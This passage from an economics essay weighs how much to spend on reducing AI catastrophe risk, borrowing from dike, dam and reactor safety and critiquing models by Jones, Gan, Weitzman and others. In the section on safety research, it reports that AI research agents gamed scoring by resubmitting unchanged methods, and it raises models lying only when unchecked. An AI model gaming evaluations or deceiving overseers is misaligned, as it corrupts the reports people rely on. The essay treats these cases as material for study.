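The package is therefore worth more than it costs. It would break even if it cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 × 400 ÷ 646, or about 0.06 percentage points, which means preventing a catastrophe in one case out of about 1,600. With the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the break-even cut falls to about 0.025 points, or one case in 4,000.

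Those assumptions matter less than they might, because Shulman and Thornley chose most of them to make the test hard to pass. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic than 0.1. They also find that about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes even if only they are counted. It comes close to failing on an alternative measure that values a year of healthy life at $100,000, which puts the benefit at $412 billion. At $50,000, a threshold US health analysts often cite, the benefit would be about half that, less than the cost.

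The 0.1-point cut is the step nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that match ours in everything we know and differ in what we don't. They claim the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds, which they call a low bar. This explains what the number means but isn't evidence for it, since a sceptic can imagine the same worlds and put the figure at 1 in 10,000.

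Shulman and Thornley do have evidence on pandemics. COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened once a century, so the pandemic measures would have to prevent a fifth of them, which Shulman and Thornley think would be easy. These measures make up about $300 billion of the itemised costs, and this argument supports them without relying on a forecast of an unprecedented event.

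AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, and there is no AI equivalent of COVID-19 to check that spending against. Shulman and Thornley's total therefore doesn't show that spending $400 billion on AI alone would be worthwhile. If the extinction risk forecast in the tournament is spread evenly up to 2100, the risk over ten years is about 0.05 percentage points on the superforecasters' median and 0.38 on the experts'. With the same life value and discount rate, a $400 billion programme would have to remove about 70% of the decade's risk to be worthwhile on the superforecasters' forecast, and 9% on the experts'. A $10 billion programme would have to remove 1.7% or 0.2%, respectively.

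So break-even analysis settles the argument over a cheap programme more easily than over an expensive one. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure could still support spending $10 billion, and would need great confidence in AI safety research to support $400 billion. (These figures leave out catastrophes that fall short of extinction, which would lower the required cuts.)

Evidence that the total risk is smaller than the break-even cut would rule out every programme. Experiments could also count against a programme by showing that its safety methods fail in the cases that matter. Successful experiments would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a method that stops today's models from deceiving their users might not work on later ones. If the break-even figure is very low, almost any proposal can claim to meet it, including one that would do nothing. The calculation also assumes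 that the programme doesn't make the danger worse, for instance by persuading a company that a risky model is safe to release.

### Ambiguity aversion

Averaging treats a disputed 1.69% the same as an agreed one, but many people don't. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People win a prize if they draw the colour they bet on. Many prefer the first urn whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the first urn for both bets implies that red and black each have a less than even chance in the second, and the two chances must add up to one.

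Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) models an ambiguity-averse person as behaving like someone who gives extra weight to the less favourable probabilities. For example, a person who weights the 3% forecast at 70% instead of 50% acts as if the risk were 2.2%. Such a person always pays more than an ambiguity-neutral person to eliminate a risk completely, because doing so also removes the ambiguity. But no AI safety programme offers complete elimination, and whether ambiguity aversion raises willingness to pay for a partial reduction depends on what the catastrophe does to the payer and on how the remedy works.

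If the catastrophe kills the payer, ambiguity aversion usually raises willingness to pay. Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey (2018), in *The Value of a Statistical Life Under Changes in Ambiguity*, start from the usual formula:

value of a statistical life = (U_alive − U_dead) ÷ [(1 − p) × M_alive + p × M_dead]

Here p is the chance of dying, U is how well off the person is in each case, and M is how much an extra dollar is worth to them. For someone who has no use for money after death, U_dead and M_dead are zero, and the value is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − p). It rises with p because people likely to die anyway have less reason to hold on to their money. Treich (2010) showed in *The value of a statistical life under ambiguity aversion* that ambiguity aversion works like an increase in p.

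The increase is tiny at the disputed probabilities. Even someone who ignored the superforecasters and acted as if the probability were certain to be 3% would value a statistical life only about 1.4% more than someone who used 1.69%. Treich similarly concluded from a numerical example that ambiguity aversion can't justify the large premium that environmental policy seems to contain.

If the victims survive but lose most of what they own, the effect can reverse. Alary and colleagues consider a measure that lowers the chance of an accident by the same amount under every forecast, so its benefit is the same under each. An ambiguity-averse person gives more weight to the forecasts in which an accident is likely, and after an accident they will miss the money they spent on prevention. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, they therefore pay less. But Berger (2014) found that when people pay one period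 before they learn the outcome, ambiguity aversion usually raises their effort, provided the effort doesn't add to the ambiguity. A government paying for AI safety today is closer to this second case.

All this assumes that people know what the remedy does. For AI they don't, and the effect of this uncertainty can be much larger than 1.4%. Suppose two programmes each cut the risk by 0.1 points on average, worth $10,000 per American at the usual value. The first works only if AI is dangerous, lowering a 3% risk to 2.8% but leaving a 0.38% risk unchanged. The second works only if AI is fairly easy to control, lowering the 0.38% risk to 0.18% but leaving the 3% risk unchanged. Someone who puts all the weight on the worse forecast would pay about $20,000 for the first programme and nothing for the second. An ambiguity-averse public should therefore put the least value on research that solves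 only the easy version of the problem.

The same split occurs in medicine. *Treatment decisions under ambiguity* (Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt, 2013) found that ambiguity aversion makes treatment more attractive when the diagnosis is uncertain, but less attractive when the treatment's effect is uncertain. With AI, both the risk and the effect of protective measures are uncertain, so a government can't simply add a premium for disputed probabilities.

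Greater ambiguity doesn't reliably increase the premium either. Bleichrodt and colleagues constructed an example in which a very ambiguity-averse person values a statistical life less when the possible probabilities are further apart. They also note that people sometimes prefer ambiguity, especially for unlikely losses such as a small chance of death. The surveys of food poisoning and nuclear waste suggest a premium for some risks, but they don't show one for AI catastrophe.

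### The dismal theorem

Weitzman argued in 2009 that ignorance about extreme outcomes could matter more than any of this. Under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The first concerns how quickly extreme outcomes become unlikely. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), this happens very quickly. Conte and Kelly (2021) give 0.13% as the chance of a result more than three standard deviations above the mean. But that figure assumes the standard deviation is known. If researchers have to estimate it from a few observations, the right curve is a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has much fatter tails. With three degrees of freedom (very little data), the chance of a result more than three estimated standard deviations above the mean is 2.9%. The chance of a result more than ten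 above is about 1 in 940, compared with less than 1 in 10^23 for the normal curve. The tail gets thinner with more data, but it remains fatter than the normal curve's for any finite amount.

The second part is the value of money in a disaster. Economists often assume that when consumption falls to a fraction C of today's level, an extra dollar becomes C^(−η) times as valuable, where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much when consumption is a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it is a hundredth.

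Suppose income has a 1 in 100 chance of falling to a tenth of its current level, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely. If a dollar becomes worth 100 times more with each tenfold fall, multiplying each chance by the value of a dollar gives 1, then 10, then 100, and the sum never stops growing. The expected value of an extra dollar is then infinite, so a society that followed the calculation would give up nearly all its income for a slightly lower risk. If each further fall is instead 1,000 times less likely, the terms are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the sum settles at about 1.1.

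Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects to the second part because an extra dollar is worth a great deal to someone close to starvation, but not an infinite amount. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. In the model, consumption falls to 1 ÷ (1 + T) of today's level when the temperature rises by T degrees. The table shows the expected value of an extra dollar, relative to its value today, under different limits on how high that value can rise.

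| Consumption at which a dollar's value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 14% of today's (6°C) | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 9% (10°C) | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% (20°C) | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| It never stops | 13.0 | infinite |

With the limit at 6°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one, and at 10°C they justify about the same amount. The infinite result depends entirely on the last row of the table.

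Weitzman agreed that a limit removes the infinity, and he put one in his own model, derived from something like the value of a statistical life extended to civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the limit comes at about 1% of today's consumption, where a dollar is worth roughly 10,000 times as much as today. If it is 1,000 times, the limit comes at about 0.1%, where a dollar is worth a million times as much. Nobody knows which is right, and Weitzman thought an analysis that depends on such a number can't be precise. He concluded that vague probabilities of extreme disaster are a reason to take the disaster more seriously, which he called a "generalized precautionary principle".

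Nordhaus disputes the assumptions on several grounds. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, he argues, people would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. A fat tail is also not enough on its own, because it has to be fat relative to people's aversion to risk (η). Nordhaus used economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate how quickly collapses become rarer as they get larger. He concluded that η would have to be at least about 4 to produce the infinite result, while economists usually take it to be 2 or 3. That evidence is weaker for a global catastrophe, because the rest of the world was still functioning when each of those countries' economies collapsed.

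Nordhaus's best point for AI is that the theorem doesn't include the effect of any policy. An infinite expected loss doesn't justify a measure that can't prevent the worst outcomes. If some asteroids are too big to deflect, they shouldn't affect how much we spend on deflection, however bad an impact would be. Likewise, the chance that AI will become impossible to control is no reason to buy a programme that works only on controllable systems.

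The theorem doesn't apply to the older hazards. A dike failure can drown only the people behind the dike, so engineers can work out the largest possible loss from a map. AI catastrophe has no such local limit, but the loss is still finite if the analyst counts only people alive today. At $10 million each, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The calculation then has an answer, although anyone who thinks the end of civilisation is worse than the sum of those deaths will consider that figure too low. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for deciding when cost-benefit analysis applies.

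### Waiting for better evidence

A government that doubts the forecasts could wait until it knows more, but whether this is wise depends on what it can undo later. Pindyck points to two irreversibilities in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which favours acting early, and money spent on insulation or new engines can't be recovered, which favours waiting. AI policy has both, because extinction is permanent, while the money spent on a safety programme and the benefits lost by delaying technology may also be impossible to recover.

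To compare them, suppose the programme that removes a tenth of the risk costs $5,000 per American. Buying it now brings an average net benefit of $16,900 − $5,000, or $11,900. If researchers could first find out which forecast was right, the government would buy the programme only if it was the 3% forecast. It would then gain $25,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $12,500. The information is therefore worth $600 per person, the average saving from avoiding a bad purchase.

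In this example, the government should wait for the answer only if the delay would lose less than 4% of the programme's benefit. It could wait about three years if the risk is spread evenly over 78 years, but only a few months if most of the risk falls within the next decade.

If the programme costs $15,000 instead, acting at once brings only $1,900 on average, while knowing the answer first brings $7,500. The government could lose more than a third of the benefit by waiting and still do better than by acting at once. A disputed probability is therefore a better reason to delay expensive measures than cheap ones, and also a reason to pay for research into the risk itself.

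This assumes that research can settle the matter in time. According to a summary quoted on the economics site Econlib, Nordhaus argued that humanity could learn about climate dangers and correct its course. Weitzman doubted that people could learn enough about extreme warming quickly enough, given how slowly the climate responds to a change in emissions. For AI, tests of new models might provide some evidence early enough. But if the first clear proof of danger is the loss of control itself, it will come too late to guide spending on prevention.

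### Rules that avoid probabilities

The best-known alternative to using disputed probabilities is the precautionary principle, whose weak and strong versions have different faults. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 environment conference, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone would disagree, but officials still need a probability, or at least a break-even figure, to work out which measures are cost-effective.

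A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe until its makers prove it safe. This gives a clear answer only when only one option is dangerous. If advanced AI might cause extinction but might also prevent a deadly pandemic, the principle forbids both building it and doing without it.

Minimax regret treats the two sides alike. For each option, the official works out the largest regret, meaning how much worse the option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option with the smallest. If the programme costs $5,000 per person, buying it wastes $1,200 of that if the superforecasters are right, while not buying it forgoes $25,000 per person if the experts are right. The second regret is larger, so the official buys the programme.

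With two forecasts and a choice between buying and not buying, however, minimax regret amounts to assuming that each forecast is equally likely to be right. The two regrets are equal at a cost of $16,900, which is also the price at which the programme stops being worth buying if the forecasts are averaged with equal weights.

It is also more sensitive to alarming forecasts than averaging is. If a third forecaster put the risk at 30%, the official should then pay up to about $152,000 per American, even if almost nobody believed that forecaster. An official who averaged the forecasts and gave this one a 1% chance of being right would pay at most about $19,700.

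Adding an option that the official rejects can also change the choice. At $18,000, the official using minimax regret turns the programme down. Suppose someone then proposes an emergency shutdown of AI that would bring a net gain of $30,000 per person if the experts are right and a net loss of $40,000 if the superforecasters are. The shutdown has the largest possible regret of the three options, so the official rejects it. But doing nothing could now mean missing a gain of $30,000, while the largest regret from buying the programme is $18,000. The official therefore buys the programme, although its cost and effect have not changed.

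A government could also plan for the worst case, as dam engineers did with the probable maximum flood. The worst case for AI is easy to name, but planning only for that case sets no limit on spending.

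## What extra spending on dikes and on AI safety buys

Planning only for the worst case would put no limit on dike spending, because a higher surge is always conceivable. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, set a limit by comparing the cost of extra height with the damage it would prevent. The resulting standard depends on the price of safety as well as on how much people want it.

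### The optimal height of a dike

In the simplest version of the problem, a town raises its dike once. It pays for the extra height and also, on average, for the floods that still get through:

total cost = kX + p0 × e^(−aX) × V ÷ r

- X is the added height in metres, and k is the cost of each added metre.
- p0 is the yearly chance of a flood with the present dike.
- a measures how fast height buys safety. If the chance falls tenfold with every 0.7 m, a is ln 10 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.3 per metre.
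- V is the loss from one flood, including deaths at the value of a statistical life.
- r is the yearly interest rate. Dividing a yearly loss by r turns it into a lump sum: at 2%, losing €2 every year for ever is as bad as losing €100 today.

Another metre adds k to the building cost and reduces the expected damage at a rate of a × p × V ÷ r, where p is the chance of a flood at the height already reached. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the optimal yearly failure probability p*:

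p* = kr ÷ (aV)

The flood probability at which a town should stop building does not depend on the starting probability p0. A town with a poor dike has to build more to reach it than a town with a good one.

Suppose raising a dike by a metre costs €100 million, the interest rate is 2%, a flood would do €10 billion of damage, and the yearly chance of a flood falls tenfold with every 0.7 m of height. Then the optimal yearly chance, p*, is about 1 in 16,000. If the present chance is 1 in 1,000, the town adds 85 cm for €85 million, which lowers the present value of expected damage from €500 million to €30 million. One more centimetre would cost €1 million and save slightly less than that.

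The town would have paid up to €470 million for this improvement and got it for €85 million, so its spending is a poor measure of its willingness to pay.

### The same preferences at a different price

The towns in the next table all face €10 billion of damage and a 2% interest rate, and differ only in their ground and building costs.

| Cost per metre | Height for a tenfold drop | Optimal yearly failure probability |
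|---|---|---|
| €20 million | 0.7 m | 1 in 82,000 |
| €100 million | 0.7 m | 1 in 16,000 |
| €100 million | 1.4 m | 1 in 8,200 |
| €500 million | 0.7 m | 1 in 3,300 |
| €500 million | 1.4 m | 1 in 1,600 |

Neither a town's safety standard nor its budget shows how much its people care about floods. The first town's standard is fifty times stricter than the last town's, but that doesn't mean its people care fifty times as much. Starting from a flood probability of 1 in 1,000, the town that pays €500 million per metre of dike, with each 0.7 m cutting that probability tenfold, should spend about €180 million. That is twice as much as the town that pays €100 million a metre should spend, yet it ends up with five times the chance of a flood.

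The Dutch dike standard of "1 in 10,000" depends on what it costs to raise a dike, so an AI rule that copies the number also builds in that cost. The Bureau of Reclamation's floor of 1 in a million for dams also partly reflects cost.

Valuing safety more highly changes the budget less than one might expect. If the town in the example valued everything behind the dike twice as much, the standard would tighten to 1 in 33,000, but meeting it would mean raising the dike only another 21 cm, at an extra cost of €21 million.

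The real Dutch figures show that spending on dikes reveals little about willingness to pay for protection. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* lists the inputs that the first Delta Committee, which advised the government, used for South Holland: flood damage of 24.2 billion guilders, a cost of 110 million guilders to start work plus 40.1 million for each metre the dike was raised, and an interest rate of 1.5% after adjusting for growth. The optimum was to raise the dike from 3.25 m to 5.83 m, which gave a failure probability of 1 in 125,000.

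On those inputs, the old dike had about a 1-in-50 chance of failing each year, so the expected damage, expressed as a lump sum, was about 32 billion guilders. Preventing nearly all of it cost about 214 million, a return of 150 to one. People who valued South Holland at a hundredth as much would still have raised the dike by about a metre.

Politicians then chose 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 125,000, which on the committee's figures saved about 83 cm of dike height and 33 million guilders. Engineers expected floods to be less likely than the design water level, because a dike can usually hold back somewhat more water than its design requires. But TU Delft reports that a national risk analysis later found floods to be more likely than that in most of the protected areas. River dikes built for a 1-in-1,250 water level often had about a 1-in-100 chance of failing each year, because the soil in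 or under a dike can give way before water reaches the top. Van Dantzig's formula covers only overtopping, so it overstated how much another metre of height would reduce the risk.

Reactors can have the same fault. At the imaginary plant with two diesel generators in one basement, adding a third there would lower the chance of losing them all only from 11 to 10 in 10,000, because a flood that disabled two would also disable the third. Moving one of the two uphill instead would lower it to about 1 in 10,000. The effect of spending depends heavily on what engineers buy, even where they can calculate it.

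A fixed probability also becomes outdated as the economy grows. The formula keeps p* × V constant, at about €600,000 of expected damage a year in the example, so p* has to fall as the town gets richer. Eijgenraam, in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, used a fuller model and reached a similar result, that under some conditions the best policy keeps the expected yearly loss within a constant range. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* presents a successor to van Dantzig's model, in which the best plan is to raise the dike periodically. TU Delft gives intervals of several decades for ordinary dikes and almost a century for storm surge barriers, which are expensive to start work on.

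### Jones's model of AI spending

Engineering enters the dike formula only through k ÷ a, the cost of cutting the chance of a flood by 63% (1 − 1/e). In the example, this is €30 million. Nobody has measured the equivalent cost for AI, so economists have to assume it.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers a person who divides income between consumption c and AI safety x. The extinction risk δ(x) falls as x rises, and V is the value of the life ahead if the person survives. The best choice satisfies

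u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

where u′(c) is what another dollar of consumption is worth today, −δ′(x) is how far another dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, and β discounts the future. This is the dike rule again: spend until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety.

For the risk itself, Jones uses the dike curve with a floor under it:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αx)

Without spending, the risk is δ0. Money can remove only the share φ, and α measures how effective it is. The best share of national income to spend each year, s, is then roughly

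s ≈ φδ0L − 1 ÷ (ξT)

L is the discounted value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of income. T is the number of years until the risk arrives, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a whole year's national income would eliminate. The first term is willingness to pay, and the second is a deduction for ineffective spending. This deduction grows as ξ shrinks.

Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable, that arrives in ten years. It also assumes that spending a year's national income would eliminate half of the removable part, and that L is about 120. Willingness to pay is then 60% of income, and subtracting the deduction of 20% leaves 40%. The approximation fails for a share that large, and solving the equation numerically gives 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

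In this model, the best spending is zero when ξ × T × willingness to pay is below 1. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.6 if spending is a fifth as effective or if only a fifth as much of the risk can be removed, and to 0.3 if the total risk is 0.1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, in which the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

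Jones's August 2025 slides use the same inputs and give the same results. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases.

### A problem with the 15.8%

Jones's baseline result doesn't fit the $10 million value of life it starts from. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per statistical life. Removing the whole 1% would be worth $100,000, which is still less than the spending.

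The cause appears to be mismatched units. Spending in the model is a share of ten years' income, but the value of life, L, is about 120 times *one* year's income, so the benefit looks ten times too large next to the cost. With both in ten-year units, L is 12 and willingness to pay is 6% of income. That is less than the deduction, which is still 20%, so the best spending is zero. The table shows the solutions to Jones's full equation with mismatched and matched units.

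| Change from the baseline | Jones's result, GDP per year | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 80% of the risk removable instead of 50% | 20.8% | 0 |
| 20% of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | about 5% |

The zeros depend on Jones's pessimistic guess about effectiveness, so they are not a case against AI safety spending. That guess implies that spending 1% of GDP for a year would remove only 0.7% of the removable risk, at about $26 million per American life saved. If the same money removed 5%, each life saved would cost less than $4 million, which would be a bargain.

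Jones also gives a rougher estimate, which assumes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01%. That gives 1.8% of GDP a year, or about 0.18% after the same correction, which is still about $56 billion a year. This estimate also depends on an effectiveness figure that nobody has measured.

It is unclear what extra spending on AI safety would buy. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI. If a government slows development, the main loss is the delay in AI's benefits, which doesn't appear in any safety budget. A post about another economic model, *the economics of p doom*, reports that very large safety spending is justified and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop the most powerful AI at all.

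### What safety research has achieved so far

Some safety research has clearly worked, at least on faults that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on the language model Claude Opus 4.8 research ways to reduce ten faults in small open models. These included lying under pressure, agreeing with users' mistakes and obeying disguised harmful requests. An agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

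The agents' top method beat the untreated model for all ten faults, on a test the agents never saw. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they could try around 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

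In a further experiment, the model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The model trained on these examples scored 65% on a safety audit. The version that the AI company Anthropic released, after its full safety training, scored 72%.

Nobody can convert these scores into a probability of catastrophe. Suppose a new method halves how often a model lies in tests, from 10% to 5%. A reactor engineer who halves a pump's failure rate can use a fault tree to calculate the new probability of core damage, but nobody has a fault tree that links lies in tests to loss of control. The probability of catastrophe might halve if the catastrophe would begin with the kind of lie the tests catch, but it might not change at all if it would begin with a lie the model tells only when nobody can check.

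Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only a proxy for how models behave in use, and that they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They also warn that some faults have no test yet, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models. Rare faults are especially hard to rule out. By the 3/N rule, it takes about 3 million trials without a failure to show that failures are rarer than one in a million, and the trials have to resemble the situations that matter.

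Safety research could also make things worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research by AI agents could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. If such research led a company to release a dangerous model, the *a* in the dike formula would be negative, and more spending would raise the risk. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

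Asteroid defence is much easier to test than methods for controlling superintelligent AI, which nobody can try out on a harmless example. In 2022 NASA, the US space agency, deliberately changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city, showing that the method works on the kind of object it is meant for. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, guesses that such efforts have halved the risk of a devastating impact, at a cost of roughly $0.75 million per American life.

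### Two guesses at the price of safety

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, says that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes, so Gan's model uses a figure derived from a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if companies develop AI at full speed and about 40% under strict regulation. Gan treats the regulation as a twelve-month pause in which safety research continues, and calculates that each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of the danger from all later AI models to produce that drop. Because the 8.3% is derived from the 40% estimate, any doubt about that estimate applies equally to it.

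Gan's and Jones's figures imply very different prices for a 63% cut in the risk that research can remove. With Jones's baseline, the cut costs about 1.4 years of US GDP, or $45 trillion. With Gan's, it takes just under a year of research using 5% of a leading company's computing power. As a rough guide to the cost, 5% of the whole $567 billion in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, would be $28 billion.

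If half of a 1% risk can be removed, cutting that half by 63% is worth about $11 trillion to Americans. That is a quarter of what the cut would cost under Jones's assumption and nearly 400 times what it would cost under Gan's. Gan's price leaves out the cost of a year's delay and applies to a period when AI can already automate software engineering, so the two prices are not exactly comparable. Still, they differ more than a thousandfold, far more than the eightfold difference between the median forecasts of extinction in the 2022 tournament. Doubling the value of a life to allow for dread would make little difference to the gap between the prices.

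### How fast the field could absorb more money

Current spending on AI safety is far below Jones's figures. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. This is a weak source, a pseudonymous forum post written with the help of AI, and its total is too low if it leaves out safety work inside AI companies. Jones's minimum of 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), or about 3,000 times the forum post's figure. Lashkari puts US spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP and all US investment in AI at about 1%.

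At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, $310 billion would employ a million researchers full time, but training that many would take years. Improving dikes also takes years, even though engineers know what to build. The Dutch gave themselves until 2050 to meet the standards they adopted in 2017.

Money could be spent faster on AI agents. At $4 an hour, the same sum would keep almost 9 million of them running day and night, not counting the cost of the chips they use for experiments. But someone has to build the tests that the agents try to do well on and check what they produce. Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow on harder faults, some of which may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour.

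More computing power may bring diminishing returns too. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power it gets. A company that raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 100% would then learn about safety only 2.7 times as fast.

That computing power has to be taken from serving customers or building stronger models, as Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The 5% is an assumption, well below what some have promised or asked for. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. A year later Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

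A smaller programme would avoid most of these limits. Shulman and Thornley's package includes at most $10 billion for AI over ten years, or up to $1 billion a year. That is up to ten times the 2024 estimate and would pay for up to about 3,300 researchers.

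## Local losses and global losses

Van Dantzig's dike formula multiplies the damage from a flood by its yearly probability. This works for a flood in one province because the rest of the country can help pay for repairs. An AI catastrophe could strike every country at once, which affects how much people should pay to prevent it and who would pay.

### Aid, insurance and rebuilding

After a flood, other regions send aid, insurers pay claims and residents rebuild. Aid costs each giver little as long as givers greatly outnumber victims. If one of 100 equal regions loses a year's output, the other 99 can replace it by giving up about 1% of theirs. If 50 regions lose theirs, the other 50 would have to give up half of theirs to share the loss equally, leaving every region with half its usual output.

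Insurance fails for a similar reason. Suppose each of 100 regions has a 1% chance a year of a flood that costs €10 billion, and each pays an insurer €100 million a year. The insurer collects €10 billion a year and pays for an average of one flood a year. If the floods are independent, a year with more than five of them happens less than once in a thousand years, so a moderate reserve is enough. If one cause floods all 100 regions together, each region's chance is still 1% a year, but when the flood comes the insurer owes €1 trillion, or a hundred years of premiums. Insurers pass some of their risk to companies in other parts of the world, but that doesn't help if the same disaster strikes there too.

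Rebuilding takes people, skills and tools but doesn't strictly need outsiders, so it can still happen after a global loss short of extinction. The influenza of 1918–19 killed 4% to 5% of the people of Europe and the United States, yet Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, note that it had little effect on output or survivors' consumption. Nobody knows how much larger a loss people could recover from. The catastrophes that Shulman and Thornley consider, with at least 5 billion deaths, could leave about 3 billion people with nobody outside to help them.

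Dam failures and reactor accidents, like dike failures, cause local damage. People can rebuild, although after a reactor accident they may have to do so somewhere else. Some AI catastrophes would also be local. If terrorists used AI to make a weapon and attacked one city with it, the rest of the country could still send help.

The loss of aid and insurance raises willingness to pay even if everyone survives. Suppose a person's wellbeing is −1 ÷ C, where C is their consumption, so that money matters more to them the poorer they are. They face a probability p of losing a share L of their consumption. The largest share w that they would give up to remove the danger satisfies

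1 ÷ (1 − w) = 1 + p × L ÷ (1 − L)

If people face a 1% chance of losing 1% of their consumption, the average loss is 0.01%, and they would pay almost exactly that to avoid the risk. If they have the same chance of losing half, the average loss is 0.5%, and they would pay 0.99%, about twice as much. If they could lose 90%, the average loss is 0.9%, and they would pay 8.3%, about nine times as much. Multiplying loss by probability therefore gives an accurate estimate of what people would pay to avoid a flood whose cost a whole country shares, but a much too low estimate for a disaster that impoverishes everyone.

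### Why $10 million cannot be multiplied up

For large risks of death, simple multiplication instead overstates willingness to pay. The $10 million value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks. Multiplying it by a 10% risk of death gives $1 million, which is more than most people could pay.

A simple utility function takes account of what people can afford. Suppose someone has resources W, which give them satisfaction W^a if they live and none if they die. The most they would pay to remove a risk p of dying is the amount v for which

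(W − v)^a = (1 − p) × W^a

On the left they are sure to live but have less money, and on the right they keep the money and take the risk. Solving for v gives

v = W × [1 − (1 − p)^(1/a)]

For a tiny risk this is almost exactly p × W ÷ a, so W ÷ a is the value of a statistical life. Martin and Pindyck estimate an American's lifetime consumption at roughly $1.6 million. With that as W, a must be 0.16 for the value of a statistical life to be $10 million. For someone who can draw on only one year's income of $60,000, a must be 0.006.

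| Risk removed | $10 million × risk | Paid from $1.6 million | Paid from $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,970 | $9,200 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $97,400 | $48,800 |
| 10% | $1 million | $772,000 | $60,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.58 million | $60,000 |

If people can spread payment over their lifetimes, scaling up their willingness to pay in proportion to the risk gives nearly the right figure for a 1% risk and one about 30% too high for a 10% risk. Jones's figure of $100,000 for a 1% risk is therefore about right. On the same assumptions, the Australians who accepted a ten-year delay to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5% would value that cut at about $400,000, rather than the $450,000 that proportional scaling gives.

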